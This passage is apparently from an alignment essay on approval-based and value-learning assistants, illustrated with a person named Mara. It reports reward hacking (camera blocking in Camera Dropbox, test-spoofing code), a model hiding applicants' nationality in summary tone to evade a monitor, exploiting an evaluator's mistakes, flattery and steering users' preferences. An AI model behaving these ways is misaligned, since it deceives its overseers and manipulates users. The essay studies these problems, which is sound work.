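Another commenter doubted that the AI could even give her the answers. Mara would like the assistant to tell her the best schedule, but if she hasn't worked it out, no particular schedule looks better to her than many others. The AI could treat "tell her the right answer" as a single action. But then it could also treat "do the right thing" as one, which would bring back the unrestricted optimisation that the proposal was meant to prevent. Demski said he would try to prove that the AI can do what he claimed.

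This difficulty comes from how the AI describes its choices. Demski had already noticed that a rule covering every possible stream of evidence would be too large for anyone to judge. He suggested that the AI choose among compact descriptions of its policy, but admitted that a short computer program can still be impossible to understand, and that it isn't clear what would count as describing one correctly.

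### Are human probabilities worth using?

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was not sure that he had any probabilities an AI should adopt. He was very confused about what his probabilities should be, and thought he might gladly change them if someone solved a few philosophical problems for him. Whether an AI should adopt them depended on what probabilities are. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. But if they measure something more like how much he cares about each world, perhaps the AI should learn his.

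Demski replied that Dai's uncertainty is itself one of his beliefs. Since Dai expects some philosophical arguments to change his mind, an AI that used his probabilities would act differently if it came across those arguments, and might put a lot of effort into looking for them. Similarly, if Mara thinks weather models are better than her own guesses, an assistant that uses her beliefs will check them. This works when she knows which sources to trust, but it can't correct a belief that she would defend against all evidence. Demski accepted policy alignment only as far as he accepted updateless decision theory, "which is not entirely", and he didn't know whether anyone's current probabilities contain anything worth locking in.

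A person's beliefs can also be incoherent. Mara might say there is a 60% chance that the class will be full, and later say there is a 60% chance that it won't be. Demski concedes that the AI would have to work out which parts of her beliefs are real and which are irrational, just as a value learner does with her utilities. If both her beliefs and her utilities are incoherent, the AI needs normative assumptions about both.

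### A person without a utility function

Armstrong objected that Demski had hidden part of the appeal of approval-based agents by assuming that people have a utility function. For Armstrong, part of the appeal was that people can express meta-preferences that are sometimes incoherent, such as "yeah, I want to do X, but don't force me to do it". Demski agreed that his approach may offer better ways than value learning does to drop the assumption of a utility function. He had wanted to deal with the simpler case first, and said he might write about the general one later.

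Armstrong's example describes Mara's attitude to the class almost exactly, but other cases are harder for the formula. A complete state of the world includes who booked the class, so U_H can be lower for evenings when the assistant makes her go. If it is, a policy-aligned assistant would leave the booking to her.

Mara's other difficulties are more serious. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is less demanding than von Neumann and Morgenstern's in one respect, because it replaces independence with a condition that Broome calls averaging. This condition requires that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" ranks somewhere between them. But the theory still requires a complete and transitive ranking of every proposition except the impossible one. Mara can't rank the two jobs, and her preferences about evenings may be circular, so probutilities can't represent her preferences, just as utilities couldn't.

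Demski's basic claim that a person wants a helper to do what she prefers it to do might survive without the formula. Mara can still prefer, for example, that the assistant ask both employers for another week. One could require that an action look better than doing nothing, judged by her own beliefs, under each of the utility functions she might be using. Under that rule, the assistant would ask for more time if she thought the request was harmless, but wouldn't accept either job if she was worried about losing the other. This is only a sketch, and it assumes that doing nothing is an acceptable fallback, which it isn't once both offers are about to lapse.

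### Consent and correct behaviour

Demski later sketched a helper that acts only with a person's informed consent. It does nothing until it is confident that she wants it to act and understands the consequences. He illustrates the difference from value learning with a golem that hates every moment of its existence but believes it loves life. A helper that pursued the golem's real preference might kill it, while one that respected the golem's autonomy would talk to it without trying to persuade it that it wants to die.

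The consent can be implicit. If the robot knows that someone takes cream in her coffee, it can add the cream without asking, because a robot that needed permission for every movement would be useless. She also doesn't have to understand every effect of what the robot does. Its walk to the shop for bananas may change which hurricanes occur years later, and she can consent to the errand without knowing that. But if the robot chose its route to cause storms that would wreck the economy, it would need separate consent.

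Consenting to one action requires less of Mara than ranking everything that might happen. Demski nevertheless doubts that the approach helps with irrational people, because the robot still has to infer her beliefs to know whether she is informed, and her desires to know whether she consents. He thinks its main advantage is as a safeguard if value learning goes wrong. One reader objected that people value autonomy, so a good enough value learner would respect it anyway. Demski replied that building in respect for autonomy separately is useful in case the value learner isn't good enough.

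Demski's *Learning Normativity* moves further from utility functions. He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He suggests that norms come from complex negotiation between people and needn't result from maximising anything. His main example is language. Nobody can state all the rules of English, large collections of text contain mistakes, and native speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence. Children still learn correct usage, and some end up speaking better than their teachers.

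An AI that learned this way would not treat any feedback or scoring rule as final. If Mara rated a reminder 0.3 on a tired evening, the assistant would first take the rating at face value. If she later told it not to take her tired ratings too seriously, it would reinterpret the earlier rating, and it could also learn that she sometimes overstates such instructions. The designers would have to choose a starting interpretation, but Mara could correct it. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* explains that a fixed score is dangerous because people who specify one mean that "good things are roughly in this direction", but the system treats it as an exact definition of what is good.

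Mara could also give feedback on how the assistant thinks. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* observes that people can often point out that something is wrong even when they can't supply a utility function for what they want. Mara might object to the assistant reasoning that her tired evenings don't count, regardless of what it then booked. For this to work, the assistant has to generalise from her objection to similar reasoning elsewhere, including the reasoning it uses to interpret feedback. One reader doubted that people can give good feedback at such abstract levels, where they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case.

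Demski tried to build such a system from quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of a set of options believed to be safe. If Mara's assistant chose from the best tenth of the actions she ordinarily accepts, it would rarely pick the one whose rating it had overestimated most. In his design, further quantilizers choose the scoring rule, the safe options and the percentage, and the process repeats until another round makes no difference. He found that the design failed some of his own requirements. Once the system had translated a piece of feedback into an update, it couldn't reinterpret that feedback. Harmful programs in an early round could also introduce subtle flaws into later rounds and disappear before anyone could object to them.

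The comparison with language is weakest where Mara's preferences are circular. English speakers agree about most sentences, so a learner has something to get right even if nobody can define it. If Mara's preferences are still circular after she has made every correction she wants to make, there may be no correct ranking for the assistant to learn.

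## When approved steps lead to results the person rejects

An approval-based assistant only has to predict which available action Mara would rate highest, so it doesn't need a ranking of her evenings. But it takes many actions in one evening, and she may reject their combined result. Christiano argues that if the overseer is coherent, steps she rates highly will lead to overall behaviour she approves of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it. Mara's preferences aren't coherent, so this argument doesn't apply to her.

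### Three swaps at £1 each

Suppose the assistant has booked the class for seven o'clock and can change the booking for £1, a fee too small to affect Mara's preferences. She usually prefers the film to the class, so she would rate the swap 0.7 and keeping the class 0.3, and the assistant makes the swap. For the same reason, it then swaps the film for work, and work for the class. She is back where she started and £3 poorer. At one change a minute, the assistant would spend £60 in an hour and she would still be going to the class.

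Mara would probably do better by herself. If she decided afresh each time and accepted each swap with 70% probability, she would make all three only 34% of the time. The assistant makes all three every time, because it always takes the action with the higher expected rating.

The same thing can happen to someone whose preferences are coherent on any given evening. Suppose Mara's circle comes from three equally common rankings, one each for evenings when she is rested, has a deadline or is tired. She would approve each swap on two evenings out of three, so an assistant that predicted only her average rating would make all three swaps. But on any one evening, she would approve only two of them. Here the assistant can avoid the problem by predicting her ratings for tonight.

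If her preferences are circular even tonight, the assistant could remind her before the third swap that she started with the class and has already paid £2 to leave it. She would presumably refuse to pay another £1 to go back. But she would then be left with work and £2 poorer, even though she preferred the class to work at the start. The reminder stops the payments only if her preferences among whole histories of swaps and payments aren't circular too.

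The assistant could also tell her in advance which swaps it will offer. Suppose the offers end as soon as she refuses one, and she judges each swap by the activity she will end up with. If there is only one offer, she accepts it and gets the film. If there are two, she knows that she would go on to swap the film for work. She prefers the class to work, so she refuses the first offer and keeps the class. If there are three, she knows that swapping the film for work would lead back to the class, so she accepts the first offer and stops at the film. In general, she ends up with the film if the number of offers is odd and the class if it is even. Her ratings are now consistent with how she expects to rate later offers, but her evening depends on how many offers the assistant plans to make.

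Another fix is to have her rate whole plans. She can keep the class for nothing, get the film for £1, get work for £2, or trade all the way back to the class for £3. She would certainly rate the last plan below the first. Her preferences among the first three still form a circle, but numerical ratings can't, so her ratings have to be transitive even though her preferences aren't. Which plan she rates highest may depend on how the assistant presents the list. The number of plans also doubles with each yes-or-no decision, so ten decisions would give her 1,024 plans to rate. She would also be judging long stretches of the future again, which rating single actions was supposed to avoid.

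Mara could instead commit in advance to at most one paid change per evening. This limits her loss to £1, but how she spends the evening then depends on what the assistant booked first. She gets the film if it booked the class, work if it booked the film, and the class if it booked work. The assistant also has to refuse a second swap that she would rate 0.7 at the time, so her earlier judgement has to overrule her later one. This requires some consistency over time, but much less than a complete ranking would. This rule seems the most practical repair for small decisions like these, because Mara chooses it herself and has to do so only once.

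### Counting the future twice

Mara's rating of a step already includes a judgement of where it leads. So training an assistant to maximise the sum of her ratings over the whole evening, as reinforcement learning does with rewards, can backfire when the aim is to make it less short-sighted.

Suppose the class is full. Mara would rate adding her to the waiting list 0.8, doing nothing 0.5, and taking her off the list 0.3. The 0.8 reflects her chance of getting into the class. If the assistant has ten actions left, it could add her once and then do nothing:

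0.8 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.3

Or it could add her and take her off again five times:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.3 = 5.5

The second plan has the higher total, although it leaves her off the list. The assistant has collected credit for the same class five times.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this mistake. In reinforcement learning, the reward of a situation is how good it is in itself, and its value also includes the rewards that are likely to follow. A learned reward function confuses the two if, apart from its zero point and unit, it equals

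(1 − λ) × reward + λ × value,

where λ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and measures the degree of confusion.

The main example has three states. A system spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of success. When an attempt succeeds, the system reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can go on to a goal with a large reward, after which it returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and attempts to leave succeed 1% of the time. A system that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 points per step. One that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

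Now suppose the learned reward function gives the intermediate state 5 points because it leads to the goal. Staying there appears to earn 5 points per step and moving on only 1.03, so the system stays. Any reward above 0.99 points would keep it there. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion leads to the worst possible behaviour if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach.

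Common training methods can produce this confusion. Designers ask people to choose between two short clips of behaviour and assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider how promising the situation is at the end of each clip. If each pair shows two single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, a system with unlimited data will learn the value of each state and treat it as the reward. In the example, the values of the intermediate state and the goal are 97 and 99 points above the ordinary state's. The system would therefore treat the intermediate state as almost as good as the goal and much easier to stay in.

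In the extended version of the paper, Marklund and colleagues describe an AI trained in 2018 to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from learned rewards. The player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but the AI climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI rewarded for each short success might never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient stops coming and the rewards end.

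The proof covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards fit their definition exactly. They expect trouble where a system can rarely return to the goal but can easily repeat an unrewarding step towards it. Mara's waiting list is an example, because the class takes place once but the assistant can add her to the list repeatedly.

One remedy is to learn reward and value separately. In a model that Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, sets out in lecture notes, a person judges a clip by

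the rewards within it + the value of the situation at the end.

The system estimates both parts from people's choices and can then pursue only the reward. This addresses the cause of the problem, but Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two parts perfectly may be too difficult, and their example shows that even slight confusion between them can do harm.

Designers can also interpret a rating as a comparison with the best available action. The best action then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so an AI can't raise its total score by repeating a cycle of actions. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Brad Knox and others showing that exact scores of this kind leave the best policy unchanged. But when the scores were only approximately right, AIs trained to maximise their sum did poorly in several simulated tasks. If an error makes a repeatable action score even slightly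 above 0, an AI can raise its total by repeating that action.

### Training one step at a time

A simpler remedy is for the assistant to consider only the next step's rating instead of adding ratings up. Once Mara is on the waiting list, doing nothing rates 0.5 and taking her off rates 0.3, so the assistant leaves her on it.

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method from Farquhar and colleagues, adds an overseer's approval to each step's reward. The approval is her estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It replaces the later rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning would count, so the future is counted only once. If her approval exactly matched the value of the situation an action leads to under the best policy, MONA would find that policy. If it matched the value under a human expert's policy, the trained AI would do at least as well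 as the expert. Using this kind of value as a reward caused trouble in the three-state example, but a one-step learner needs it to take later consequences into account.

MONA wouldn't stop Mara's three swaps, because she approves of each one. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for a different problem, in which an AI takes several steps to exploit a faulty measure of success. In three environments, they compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards. In the programming environment, where the AI wrote its own tests, they had to prompt the model to be a "bad programmer" at the start so that training could improve it.

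The second environment involved loan applications. A language model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had created the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model incurred almost no penalty, but its decisions became almost perfect, which was possible only if it used nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to her income, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that she had very little disposable income. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little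 difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it, so the monitor wasn't the reason. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The AI earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the AI can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final results from the original study's released data:

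| Training | Blocks the camera to score twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These are large differences, but the researchers built the environments to make cheating possible and easy to detect. The last row also depends on approval calculated from a policy already known to be good, and no overseer can supply such a policy for a new task.

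Heath, an independent researcher, tested what happens when approval comes from a learned model. In his best run, the AI never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. This may be because he trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study. His approval model also predicted the probability that each action was part of the camera trick and subtracted that probability from the action's score. This requires someone to know about the trick in advance, whereas MONA's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise the cheating. The experiment therefore doesn't yet show whether ordinary, imperfect approval is good enough.

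The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues rated each loan summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The AI soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality, and the cheating returned. Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden clue, predict a good result, and raise the approval without the overseer learning why. This conflicts with Christiano's suggestion that an overseer could use hindsight and powerful advisers to improve her ratings. Both would make her better informed but would also let an AI gain her approval with plans she doesn't understand.

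MONA's protection also depends on the size of each step. If a single step covers choosing and carrying out an entire investment plan, the assistant can do all the harm within that step. Designers have to make the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate, which may be very small for a highly capable AI. A short-sighted AI could still carry out a harmful plan by taking the first step because it looks good on its own, and then finding the second attractive too.

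### Searching for the overseer's mistakes

An assistant that considers only one step at a time still does better if that step looks good to Mara. In the programming environment, a model can use a single step to write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA doesn't prevent this, and that an AI trained with it still has an incentive to mislead the person giving approval.

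The simplest way for the assistant to mislead Mara is to choose how it describes an action. She rated being pressed to choose a job 0.7 or 0.3, depending on which consideration an adviser raised first. If she would rate waiting 0.5, an assistant that decides what she hears first can get her approval to press her by starting with the more favourable consideration. The more descriptions it can try, the less her rating depends on the action itself. If wording typically shifts her ratings by 0.1 in either direction, picking the best of 20 descriptions would add about 0.19 on average. Designers can reduce the effect by having a separate system write the descriptions, or by averaging her ratings over several of them. Here the average is 0.5, a tie with waiting, which seems fair given how little she has settled.

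Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that this problem affects any AI that aims to get a high evaluation. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. At first, the two versions of the boy act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she unknowingly rates plans slightly higher when they put her son near him. The boy who cares about her judgement starts spending less time on schoolwork and more near the teacher. If he became far more intelligent, he might discover a meaningless scribble that would make her give him an absurdly high rating, whereas the boy who cares about working hard would have no reason to look for one.

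Turner argues that such an AI searches for mistakes in the evaluation because they produce the highest scores. Ryan Carey raised a similar objection about unusual actions, but Turner concludes that designers should abandon the whole approach. He is not reassured by the idea of training a better judge alongside the AI. He thinks the common claim that judging a plan is easier than devising one stops being true when the planner knows how the judge works and designs the plan to fool it.

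He acknowledges that the danger depends on how widely the AI searches. A person choosing among three research projects may overrate one because of her mood, but she won't make a catastrophic mistake that way. The same is roughly true when Mara's assistant chooses between a reminder and a booking. Having her rate whole plans, one of the repairs for the swaps, would increase the danger. A single action gives the assistant little room to influence her judgement, but a long plan could include a step whose description changes how she judges everything after it.

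Christiano had already proposed an answer in 2014: apply approval to the agent's thinking as well as its actions. Hugh, his imaginary overseer, might mistakenly give a high rating to an action he doesn't understand. An agent that optimized only for high ratings would search for such actions. But Hugh wouldn't approve of that search, so an agent that chose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of it would never start searching.

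One reader objected that this only moves the mistakes down a level, since Hugh can also misjudge a step of reasoning. Approval also can't guide every operation, because checking whether Hugh would approve of moving a number in the computer's memory would itself involve moving numbers. Christiano accepts this limit and points out that it also applies to an agent with a goal, whose smallest operations just follow its program. In both cases, the designers can choose simple rules for the lowest level that work well overall.

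The answer also depends on Christiano's assumption that the overseer is coherent, which Mara is not. That may matter less here than it did for the swaps. Her preferences about her evenings are circular, but she could consistently disapprove of an assistant that searches for the wording most likely to make her say yes. The greater difficulty is practical, because today's language models are very large trained networks and developers can't inspect or rate most of the steps inside them.

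### Flattery

Flattery is the most familiar way for an AI to win approval it doesn't deserve. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because it made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

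People may not object to flattery even when it leads them to behave worse. In two experiments that Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025, 1,604 people received advice from AI models about conflicts with others. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated these answers higher in quality. An assistant that predicted the ratings perfectly and chose the answers with the highest ones would therefore have flattered them.

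MONA doesn't stop a model from winning approval through flattery, because flattery takes only one step. Developers already do something close to MONA when they train a model on people's ratings of single replies.

Suppose Mara is tired and asks the assistant whether to skip the class. She might rate "You deserve a night off" 0.9 at the time, but 0.3 the next morning. Using the later rating seems an obvious improvement. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a similar 2025 proposal by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, in which people see a simulation of the consequences of an AI's advice before rating it, but object that feedback based on outcomes brings back the multi-step cheating that MONA is meant to prevent. Designers who want to discourage both flattery and multi-step cheating need another way to detect flattery. For an assistant that gives everyday advice, flattery is probably the more pressing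 concern, and using the later rating would be worth the risk.

### Preferences the AI can change

Value learning avoids the three swaps, because any single utility function overrules at least one of the preferences behind them.

Value learning doesn't avoid the other problems so easily. Turner makes the same objection to an AI that searches through all possible plans for the one that scores highest on a fixed utility function, because it will find plans that exploit errors in the function. Confusing means with ends is also a problem for value learning. Marklund and colleagues describe Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she likes the taste, in which case it should cook more vegetables, or chose them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream.

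A value learner has less reason to flatter Mara, because in an assistance game her praise is only evidence about what is good for her. Talking her into giving more praise would make that evidence less reliable without improving her evening. But this assumes that her preferences are fixed. If the assistant can change them, doing so may be easier than satisfying them.

Suppose the class is worth 10 points to Mara and a film is worth 6. By showing her well-chosen trailers for a month, the assistant could raise the film's value to her to 15 and lower the class's to 4. If it judges each evening by the preferences she will have at the time, it should show her the trailers, since 15 is more than 10. If it judges by her present preferences, it should not show them.

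Using her present preferences seems safer, but it would prevent changes that she might welcome. A pottery course might be worth only 3 points to her now but 15 once she had learned to enjoy it. An assistant that relied on her present utilities would never suggest it. The two cases have similar numbers but differ in how the change comes about. She might be happy to develop a taste by trying something new, but not to have the assistant engineer one. This is another meta-preference, which the assistant can respect only if it knows about it.

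Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in 2024 using a model in which an AI's actions can change a person's reward function. They compared eight definitions of alignment with such a person. Each either allowed influence the person might not want or made the AI too cautious to be useful. This suggests that value learning needs an assumption about which changes to the reward function are acceptable, as well as one about which choices are mistakes.

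They also found that giving an AI a shorter planning horizon can help somewhat. A method like MONA has an advantage here because it never credits a trailer with the higher ratings that Mara will give to films a month later. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI trained this way has no incentive to control situations beyond the current step, so the assistant would gain nothing by planning to change her tastes. But if she enjoyed the trailers and rated each one 0.8, it would keep showing them, and her tastes would change anyway. She would have rejected this outcome if someone had described it to her beforehand, though by the end of the month she might be quite content with it.
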